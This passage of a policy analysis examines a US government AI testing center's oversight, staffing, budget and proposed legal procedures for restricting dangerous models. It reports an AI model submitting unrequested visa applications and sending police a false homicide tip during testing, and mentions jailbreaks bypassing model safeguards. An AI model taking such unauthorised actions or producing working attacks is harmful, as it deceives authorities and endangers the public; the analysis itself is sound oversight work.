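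In practice, the company would probably wait. The government can apply pressure through contracts, research funding and export controls, among other means, according to Campus Technology. Ropes & Gray expects that even a truly voluntary framework could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet once their competitors take part. A large developer with a Washington office can ask officials what they want, while a smaller one that was not at the August meeting has little information about what they expect.

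### Who directs the center

The White House was involved in running the center before the June crisis. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage it with him, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters. If this account is right, Commerce shared control voluntarily.

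The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center in early June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order. The center was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

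The center published its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September, and NIST has released its draft guidance on measuring uplift. But the Associated Press reported on November 8, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

These facts are consistent if the halt applies only to assessments of American models. All three reports are about Chinese models that the developer had made public or was about to, and the framework doesn't cover open-weight models. The draft guidance concerns methods and gives no company's results. If the halt is limited in this way, the Associated Press was right about the reports that matter most for American oversight but described the halt too broadly.

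Alternatively, officials may have relaxed the halt under pressure. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish where possible. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center's reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 12 days later. The timing is suggestive, but such a detailed assessment was probably well under way before Budd wrote.

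The visible change may be small, because the center's best-known reports from before the halt were also about Chinese models. But the public has lost the prospect of a report on a new American model like the 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1. Mythos 5 is far better at hacking than either, so a similar report on it would be more useful to network defenders, and also to attackers if the testers included too much detail.

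On October 12, The Information reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said that the center's leaders had been "asked to informally report" to a White House office. No law prevents either arrangement. A formal transfer would change who supervises these officials. Under an informal arrangement, they would still work for NIST's director, Arvind Raman, but would also answer to people with more power than him.

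On October 4, Trump had also appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so intelligence officials both designate the covered models and coordinate the wider policy. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press says whether Kratsios and Cairncross answer to Clayton on the center's work.

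### The case for and against White House control

The best argument for closeness to the decision-makers is that in June officials restricted Anthropic's models with no clear sign that they had consulted the center's testers. Staff who work next to them are harder to overlook. Also, no single agency covers AI, and *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier 2026) explains that Congress created the National Cyber Director to solve this kind of coordination problem. Someone has to settle disputes among Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA, and an office inside one of them can't do that.

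Closer ties could also let the center's testers work with people who know classified attack methods. Budd, who wants the center to publish more, also wants it to work with the NSA. Speed is another advantage. Cairncross argued in August that any regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished writing it, and that the government needs a flexible network that can respond to each new incident. The Associated Press adds that being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and money.

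Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also press the center for findings against a company that the White House dislikes. The administration has already removed one director of the center, reportedly for having worked at Anthropic. If the center reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, or that a rival's model was safe, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether its scientists had reached that conclusion freely.

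Publication would help answer such doubts, because other researchers could check the methods and repeat some of the tests. The halt on publication therefore makes White House control riskier. It also affects the center's standing with the technical community. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers build better tests, and a center that takes part in this exchange is more likely to notice its own mistakes. Developers may also become less frank with testers if they think the results will go straight to political staff.

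The White House could get the benefits of working closely with the center without controlling its results. Britain's AI Security Institute has close ties to the prime minister and still publishes assessments. American officials could bring the center's scientists into meetings, give them clearances and ask them for quick answers while leaving the technical conclusions to them. The arrangement reported in October could come to work this way, but no published rule protects a finding that the White House doesn't like.

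### Whether case-by-case decisions have ended

The framework was supposed to replace the improvisation of June. But since August, the administration has dealt with several problems the framework doesn't cover, using a different method each time.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It left open the possibility that these steps would later become law. By November the administration had not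 said how it would monitor the steps.

Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. On October 9, ten days after the signing, the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads, announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

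The statement did not define an incident, so a company would have to guess whether to report a model that sent one unwanted email. It also cited no law and named no penalty for failing to report, but companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House will probably report serious incidents anyway.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has firmer legal powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify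 in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

These demands are mandatory, unlike anything in the August framework, and the FTC can use them to obtain documents that a developer would not volunteer. But the FTC investigates whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so it can examine whether a company lied about its safeguards much more easily than whether a model is too dangerous to release. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so a company negotiating with the White House over a new model may be dealing with an official whose agency is investigating it.

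In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The executive order has no procedure for such a request, because its framework covers access to models before release, and here the danger came from what researchers had already discovered with them. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. As with GPT-5.6 in June, the companies decided how far to comply with the government's request.

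## The staff, money and facilities a review body needs

To review a model within 30 days, officials need testers who can start immediately, enough computing power to run the model, and a secure place to store it. Congress can provide the money in one annual spending bill, but hiring specialists and getting them security clearances takes many months, and building a secure computing facility takes years. Officials therefore have to start on both before the models they will review exist.

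### How many evaluators

Suppose developers submit 12 models a year and the center tests each one in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and the ability to evade human control. Suppose also that testing one model in one domain takes 12 person-weeks, such as three people working for four weeks. Evaluators would spend much of that time reading. The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, points out that they have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed.

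The year's work totals 576 person-weeks (12 × 4 × 12). After leave and training, an evaluator might have 40 weeks a year for testing, so the work would require about 14 evaluators.

But 14 people would be enough only if the models arrived at even intervals. If three arrive together, the testers have 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 person-weeks of work to finish in 30 days (about 4.3 weeks), which takes about 34 people. The center has to staff for these peaks because it can't move the work to a quieter month. Nobody can test a model before the developer has built it, and results that arrive after the release can't affect it.

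At its busiest, a review body could realistically have three reviews under way at once. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 on the 9th, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the 16th and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the 26th. Even if 12 releases fell at random across the year, three or more 30-day reviews would be under way about 8 percent of the time, or about four weeks a year.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions:

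| Change to the assumptions | Evaluators needed at the peak |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Two reviews at once instead of three | 22 |
| Testing takes 22 days, leaving eight for fixes and retests | 46 |
| Each domain takes 20 person-weeks | 56 |
| Automation halves the work in each domain | 17 |
| The center tests only for cyberattacks | 8 |

The center's record suggests that 12 person-weeks per domain is a high estimate. The center has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Yet it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If 20 people had done nothing but test models since autumn 2024, each evaluation would have taken roughly 30 person-weeks, compared with 48 in the illustration. But many of the evaluations were presumably narrow, like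 the seven-day assessment of Kimi K3, and a review that might lead officials to hold back a product should go deeper.

A team of 34 would spend only about 42 percent of its year on the 12 reviews. It would need much of the rest to build new tests, assess foreign models and check American ones after release. The center could instead keep about 14 permanent evaluators and borrow 20 at busy times, but only if the borrowed people already had clearances and knew the tests.

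### Specialists and clearances

Evaluators have different specialties, so a chemist can't fill in for a hacker. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the mix of new staff the administration wants for the center. The 34 requested posts (unrelated to the 34 evaluators above) include five AI research scientists, five AI evaluations scientists, four research engineers and two senior cyber offense specialists. Eight of the 34 are for information technology, management or administrative support.

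None of the 34 job titles mentions biology or chemistry, although two posts are for "physical scientists". The center would presumably keep borrowing biologists and chemists from other agencies. The Institute for Progress also expects the Energy Department or Homeland Security to help design chemical, biological and nuclear tests. Relying on other agencies is efficient as long as they can spare the people in the month a model arrives. NIST has its own biologists, but the same request would cut its biotechnology program by 35 percent.

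A review body also needs security specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger center, called CAISI+, with 25 to 35 percent of its staff in security operations and 40 to 60 percent in technical research. The security staff would attack models, assess how others could misuse them, and protect the center itself.

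Some evaluators also need security clearances so that they can check a model's answers against classified information. Clearing a new employee for top-secret work can take many months, so someone hired when a crisis begins probably couldn't help with classified tests until it was over. Hiring people who already hold clearances avoids the wait. In September 2025, the British institute made the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency, its interim director, Transformer reported.

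### Computing, secure rooms and developers' secrets

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the most sensitive work would need 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, while Meta used about 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip-hour, running 128 chips all year would cost about $3.4 million. Running 512 would cost about $13.5 million, which is more than the center's annual appropriation.

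Developers can reduce this bill by running the tests on their own servers, and in June Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing. But testers who depend on the developer's machines can test only as much as the developer allows. They may also reveal to the company what they are looking for, which is a serious problem if their questions draw on nuclear weapons designs. Moving the model to a government computer protects the questions but puts the developer's weights at risk, and those may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a foreign state.

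A facility that both sides trust would solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists wants one that meets Security Level 5, a standard from the research organization RAND for withstanding attacks by the most capable governments. It would be physically cut off from other networks. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers. But the federation also cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's view that no existing data center or AI company is secure enough, so building such a facility would first require new research.

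Classified computing is scarce throughout the government. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as many, according to the America First Policy Institute. The smallest testing cluster in the CAISI+ proposal has more than four times that number. The institute wants the government to build or convert secure data centers with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months, mostly for the government's own use of AI. A testing office could do its work with about 500.

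NIST is short of good buildings as well as computers. The Federation of American Scientists mentions reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling". The administration's budget request would cut the agency's funding for maintenance and major repairs from $128 million to $88 million.

Security also depends on staff reading the access logs that the August framework reportedly requires. The center already has nondisclosure agreements with developers, including OpenAI and xAI, but these can't undo the theft of model weights.

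| Input | Likely time to acquire |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | About three months, the average vacancy NIST assumes for new posts |
| A team of 80 to 150 technical staff | 12 to 18 months or more |
| A top-secret clearance | Many months |
| Temporary use of the Energy Department's classified computers | Up to six months |
| A new secure facility | At least 30 months |

The last figure assumes that construction starts 12 months after approval, the earliest date in the CAISI+ timetable, and takes 18 months, which the America First Policy Institute considers ambitious. The federation expects full capacity from month 18, which seems too optimistic because work on the building would have begun only months earlier.

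### The center's budget since 2025

Several accounts put the center's 2026 funding at $55 million. One of them, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, presents that sum as an operating budget for the center's work but assigns only $10 million of it to the center.

Congress attached an explanatory statement to the fiscal year 2026 spending act, which Trump signed on January 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement provides "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science across NIST and "up to $10,000,000" for the center. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on how the money is allocated as the explanation in a conference report.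 A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) described the same split when it asked Congress for more money in April.

| Fiscal year | Center, from Congress | Center, from the loan | All NIST work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | $51 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | $56 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | None | $73 million |

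The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. It provided $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 to test models and their safeguards and to develop good practices. NIST's accounts for 2025 show a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization", which is probably the first part of the loan.

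The center lost about a third of its funding when fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, unless it had saved some of the loan or found another source. The government was just starting to use the new framework at the time. In November, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

The administration's request would more than double the center's budget, to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million, probably because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million. Only about a third of the increase would pay for salaries and benefits. The rest would go to research contracts, equipment, outside services and other costs.

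In return, NIST promises eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The number of published reports is a poor measure of what the money would buy, since the center doesn't publish most of its evaluations. The promise also conflicts with the halt on publishing assessments of American models, unless nearly all of the reports are about foreign ones.

Congress may not agree. The House's draft spending bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million in 2026 to $725 million, so any increase for the center would have to come out of a smaller total.

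### The British comparison

Transformer reported in July that the UK AI Security Institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News reported in November that the British institute's budget was about eight times the center's. The two ratios are consistent because Transformer included the loan in the center's funding. The British budget comes to about $90 million if it is six times the center's $15 million with the loan, and about $80 million if it is eight times the center's $10 million without it. The America First Policy Institute's ratio of more than ten to one compares total commitments over several years, which were over $330 million for Britain and $30 million for the United States.

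If the British institute has six times the American center's money and a little over three times its staff, it spends nearly twice as much per employee. It may be spending the difference on more computing, outside research or better pay, all of which the American center also needs.

Both offices tested GPT-5.6, and both seem to have tested Fable 5, but the developers credited only the British office, of the two, with finding vulnerabilities. The British office's larger staff would help explain this, since finding a jailbreak takes many attempts. The center may also have reported its findings privately or spent its time on questions the British office did not study. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does", given that the frontier companies are American.

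The Institute for Progress calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. The comparison shows how low a priority the center has been, but it is a bad guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one.

### The costed proposals

All the outside proposals would give the center, or a laboratory alongside it, much more than the $10 million the center gets from Congress. They differ mainly in the work they would assign.

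| Proposal | Annual cost | Staff | Other costs or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | 34 new posts | None given |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" center | $26 million | Small teams | None given |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" center | $84 million | Perhaps 150, plus support staff | None given |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | More than now | Secure data centers, with no cost given |
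| CAISI+ | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff | $155–275 million to set up |
| National AI laboratory, small version | A few tens of millions | Dozens | About 18 months to establish |
| National AI laboratory, full version | About $130 million, judging by a similar laboratory | About 700, on the same basis | About 18 months to establish |

The Institute for Progress based its estimate on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It assumed each employee would cost $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, with the rest going to benefits and overhead. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring AI progress and running the tests $13.7 million, coordinating with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million, and bringing in outside expertise $3.5 million. These total $52 million, enough for about 150 people. The rest of the $84 million would cover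 support staff, further overhead, contracts and computing.

Computing accounts for less than $6 million of that. At the illustrative price above, this money would rent about 215 chips all year, which is within the CAISI+ range, but it would not cover a secure building. The institute also assumes that most tests will last for years once built, freeing staff for other work. The center's GLM-5.2 results suggest otherwise, since one well-known science test could no longer separate strong models from weaker ones.

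An $84 million center would do much more than review models. At the institute's prices, a team of 34 evaluators to review models before release would cost about $17 million to $18 million a year, including four to six support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. Fifty-six evaluators would cost about $29 million. The administration's request of $27 million could therefore pay for a fairly thorough review of 12 models a year, though it would leave little for standards, foreign models or the center's other tasks if each review needed more work.

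CAISI+ would cost more per person because it would also run its own secure facility, fund research on controlling AI, and be ready to assess emergencies for the president. The Federation of American Scientists suggests building it in stages, starting with evaluation. This would limit waste if the threats turned out to be less serious than expected, or if the secure facility could not be built to the required standard. The proposal, from about mid-2025, set a target of early 2027 for full capacity, which the government can no longer meet.

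If Congress did nothing, the administration could still find some money. The Institute for Progress suggests moving funds from NIST's main research account, which it puts at about $1.1 billion and considers about 70 percent flexible. But in 2026 Congress reserved $405 million of the account's $1.25 billion for local projects. Under the spending act, NIST also needs approval from the appropriations committees for many such transfers, and the $10 million maximum for the center suggests that the committees would expect to be asked. A Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses looks more suitable for building secure rooms, since it typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year and the center would not need the same amount again.

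Another idea is a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. It could pay for fellowships and hire people faster than the government can. But if frontier developers donated, they would be helping to fund the people who judge their products, so the foundation would need strict rules about who could pay for what.

### Pay and hiring

Industry pays AI specialists several times what the government does. The general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal cap, and senior researchers five times or more. NIST plans to pay most of the center's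 new technical staff $143,913 and the most senior $169,279.

Agencies can pay more by offering bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from OPM, the federal personnel office. A 50 percent bonus on $169,279 would bring a scientist's pay to about $254,000, just above the general limit of $250,600 on total federal pay. OPM can waive that limit for positions it designates as critical. Few people would earn as much as they could in industry, but the offer might attract someone choosing between the center and a university.

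Slow hiring is easier to fix. OPM has given agencies direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs through 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual ranking and selection rules. "Excepted service" appointments also avoid those rules. The Defense Department can also hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" on special pay, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to let other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each under a similar power. These measures don't make candidates want the job, a limit the institute acknowledges in the case of direct hire.

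Secondments could help with busy periods. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, and share the cost with the employer. The act doesn't cover private companies. A separate exchange program does, but only the Defense Department can use it. The Institute for Progress considers secondments a useful stopgap, but not enough even for its "limited" center.

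Part-time specialists look more promising for handling peaks in the workload. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technologists, starting at the Defense Department, who would keep their private jobs and work for the government up to 130 days a year. A 30-day review contains about 21 working days, so a reservist could work on up to six reviews a year. The center could clear and train 20 reservists in advance and call them up when several models needed review at the same time.

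### Conflicts of interest

Reservists who worked for frontier developers would have a conflict of interest. An OpenAI engineer who tested an unreleased Anthropic model, for example, would return to OpenAI knowing a competitor's secrets. The center would do better to recruit reservists from universities, security firms and hospitals, and to bar them temporarily from joining a company whose rivals' models they had tested.

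Permanent staff can't keep a large stake in a company while working on matters that affect its value. The America First Policy Institute treats having to sell shares as an obstacle to recruitment, and it is one, especially for people whose shares may soon be worth far more. But the public would be right to distrust a tester who owned stock in the developer, and so would the developer if the stock were in a competitor.

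Recusal is another remedy, but a small office has few people to fill in for those who step aside. If nine people test for cyberattacks and three of them used to work for the developer, the center loses a third of that team for the review. With only three testers, it might lose everyone who understood the company's systems. A larger staff would let the center hire more people from industry without letting them judge their former employers. That would have been a better response to Collin Burns's background than removing him after four days.

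### Contractors

The government could also avoid federal pay limits by hiring a contractor to run the national AI laboratory. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, which a university or nonprofit runs for one agency under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a center can let its scientists publish while staying independent of AI companies. The Energy Department already relies on contractors to run its weapons laboratories.

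Setting up a contractor-run research center can be slow. NIST's existing cybersecurity research center took 17 months to go from public notice in April 2013 to a contract with MITRE in September 2014. The Federation of American Scientists also describes complaints about contractors drifting beyond their original tasks, agencies renewing contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and close supervision turning into micromanagement.

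Federal rules require an agency that sets up such a laboratory to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate its work. If the Commerce Department lost its best testers, it could not tell whether a contractor's report on a dangerous model was any good. The federation therefore wants an expanded center to oversee the laboratory. A contractor could supply many of the evaluators, but the center would still need senior scientists to question the results and explain them to the officials making the decision.

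### Whether the government can compete for talent

Some people would object that even with all this money, the government could hire only a second-rate team. Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers packages worth up to $1.5 billion. If the best people go to the companies, government testers will always know less than the engineers whose models they are checking, and officials may put too much trust in a weak team's approval. On this view, the government should let the companies or private auditors do the testing and spend its money checking that they do it honestly.

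The British institute is the best evidence against this, because its testers found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models that the companies thought important enough to publish. Its annual budget of $80 million to $90 million is about 6 percent of that one reported offer, so it can't be outbidding the companies for their most expensive researchers. A tester's job is to think of ways to misuse a frontier model, which doesn't require being able to build one. A good hacker or biologist with a few months' experience of AI may do it better than the engineer who trained the model. Government testers can also use classified knowledge that most company staff can't see.

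Some researchers will accept lower pay if a job offers other benefits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many senior people in industry have been seeking university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. The US Tech Force, a federal program for technologists on one- or two-year terms, drew expressions of interest from more than 35,000 people in its first month. This is weaker evidence, because expressing interest takes little effort and probably few of these people had the skills to test a frontier model.

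With the same budget, the American center might not do as well as the British one. A scientist deciding whether to join the American center would also consider the mass firings that threatened NIST's newest staff in 2025, the removal of a director because of a former employer, and the halt on publishing assessments of American models. The freedom to publish is one of the few things a government office can offer that many companies don't, and the administration can restore it without asking Congress for money.

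## The legal powers and procedures a review body needs

With more staff and money, the center could find more of the dangerous abilities in new models, but no law sets out what officials may do when it finds one. After the June shutdown, Froman argued in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without such a law the government would be left with "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. Congress or the administration would need to settle ten matters before the next hard case.

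| Matter to settle | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered | The NSA's threshold is secret and measures only cyber capabilities |
| Notice and access | Both were voluntary, with no minimum time for testing |
| Standard of evidence | Nobody had agreed on how to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak |
| Deadlines | Anthropic had less than a day to respond |
| Range of responses | A rule about foreigners took two models away from everyone |
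| Who decides | Amazon's warning went to the Treasury secretary, who does not oversee testing |
| Written reasons | The Commerce Department's letter did not specify the problem |
| Appeal | The department could reimpose its controls without a hearing |
| Publication | The administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments |
| Review after release | In October officials demanded incident reports without defining an incident |

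The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a dangerous model by emergency order, and it would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside examiners. The bill covers most of the matters in the table, though it covers some of them poorly.

### Coverage, notice and access

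A developer should be able to work out whether the rules apply to its model, which is hard when the threshold is classified. The FRONTIER Act would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It would also cover open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that officials could only raise the threshold, even if dangerous models came to need less computing. King would let officials lower the threshold and also cover models that score high enough on designated benchmarks.

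The bill does not require developers to give the government a model before release. They would have to publish a report on each new model, but could do so on release day. Congress would therefore have to require developers to notify officials and give them access to the model, including a version without safeguards.

Forty-five days of access would be reasonable. That would allow 22 days for testing, the time the center took over GLM-5.2, then 12 for the developer to fix problems, seven for a retest and four for a decision. The total is half the 90 days in an early draft of Executive Order 14409. The drawback is delay when Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. But developers already test models before release, so much of the government's work could happen at the same time.

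### The standard of evidence

No test can prove a model safe, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose many close cases. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, has called for developers to prove safety before release, as drug companies must. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* favors a less absolute requirement, borrowed from aviation and energy. A developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe for a particular use, including the evidence, assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

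Anthropic's safety case for Fable 5 might have claimed that the model's safeguards would stop users from building complete attacks on well-defended software. When Amazon reported its bypass, testers could have checked whether the bypass disproved that claim. Officials and Anthropic would still have disagreed about some things, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of justifying an emergency order on the government. The commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have relied on that wording in June, since other public models reproduced Amazon's exploit. But a separate exception for public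 information applies only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether help that GPT-5.5 already gave counts as publicly available.

### Responses, reasons and the person who decides

Officials need options between doing nothing and banning a model. They could ask for a fix, block one function, limit the model to vetted users or delay its release. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular people, uses or means of access, so officials could restrict a model's hacking abilities without taking the model away from defenders. The order would have to describe the danger, set criteria for lifting the restrictions and explain the fix, if one was possible.

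The bill gives the final decision to the commerce secretary, who would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. That makes one person accountable, but it doesn't ensure that the person understands the evidence. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had already published methods relevant to the finding. The secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by leaving the methods unpublished. Congress could close this gap by requiring the center to sign an assessment in every case and the secretary to explain any disagreement with it.

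### A hypothetical case

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act with added requirements for 60 days' notice and 45 days' access, and a company plans to release a new model on March 3, 2028.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 3 | The company notifies the center | 60 days before release (assumed) |
| January 18 | Testers receive the model and its safety case | 45 days before release (assumed) |
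| February 9 | They report a jailbreak that produces working attacks on hospital networks, which no public model they tried can do | 22 days (assumed) |
| February 21 | The company adds a new filter | 12 days (assumed) |
| February 28 | A variant of the jailbreak still works, and the secretary gives the company notice and a chance to respond | Seven days for the retest (assumed) |
| March 2 | The secretary issues a provisional order limiting the model to vetted defenders | Lasts up to 45 days |
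| March 6 | The company asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| April 5 | The secretary upholds the order | Within 30 days of the request |
| April 10 | The secretary issues and publishes a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on April 12; lasts up to 90 days |
| April 14 | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington | The court sets a schedule within 10 days |
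| May 1 | The company submits a better filter and applies to have the order lifted | Any time |
| May 15 | Testers confirm that the filter works, and the secretary lifts the order | Within 14 days of the application |

If the court had ruled against the company before May 15, the company could have appealed within 30 days. In this hypothetical case, the public gets the model 73 days late. Anthropic's models were under controls for only 18 days in June, so a formal procedure isn't necessarily faster. But in the hypothetical case, defenders have the model from the start, nobody loses a tool they already rely on, and the company knows by March 2 what it has to fix.

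The case also shows a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore restrict a model for 18 days, as in June, then withdraw the order without having to defend it in court. The hearing is a limited check, because the secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would conduct it. Keeping courts from suspending an order on its first day makes sense, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. But an independent panel could review each provisional order within a week while the order stayed in force.

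A jailbreak in a model already on the market would need a faster procedure. Congress could give the center 72 hours to reproduce the bypass and try the same tasks on weaker models, while the developer restricted only the affected function. The bill allows a provisional order without notice if the danger is too urgent to give notice first, but the secretary would have to justify skipping notice in writing and send the explanation to Congress within three days.

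The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls, but perhaps not another letter like the Commerce Department's in June, which cited a different danger, that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

### Drug review and aircraft certification

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It used the money to hire hundreds of people and phased in the deadlines over five years, aiming by 1997 to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months. The FDA planned for five years even though it had been reviewing drugs for decades, so a new office for reviewing AI models should not expect to become reliable in a year or two.

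Similar fees could end the center's annual struggle for money. If it reviewed 12 models a year, a fee of $2.25 million a model would cover the $27 million that the administration requested for it. The FDA charges more than that for a new drug application with clinical data. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee for large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Relying on fees risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Only a few developers would pay, so the center's budget would depend heavily on each. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the fees in advance and charging them regardless of the review's result.

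The parallel with drug approval fails mainly because the evidence is different. A drug company submits results from years of clinical trials on a molecule that will stay the same after approval, whereas an AI developer may change its model within weeks, and attackers will keep looking for ways around the model's safeguards.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the design, but they still work for the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. FAA officials had not fully understood the flight-control software that contributed to both. In 2020, Congress gave the agency more control over the company employees who act for it.

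Delegation therefore works only if officials know enough to notice what the company's engineers have left out. Aviation officials develop that knowledge over many years and many aircraft, and they also have established engineering standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on. AI testers have no comparable record of failures, so an AI agency that delegated reviews to companies now would have less to check those reviews against.

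### The bills in Congress

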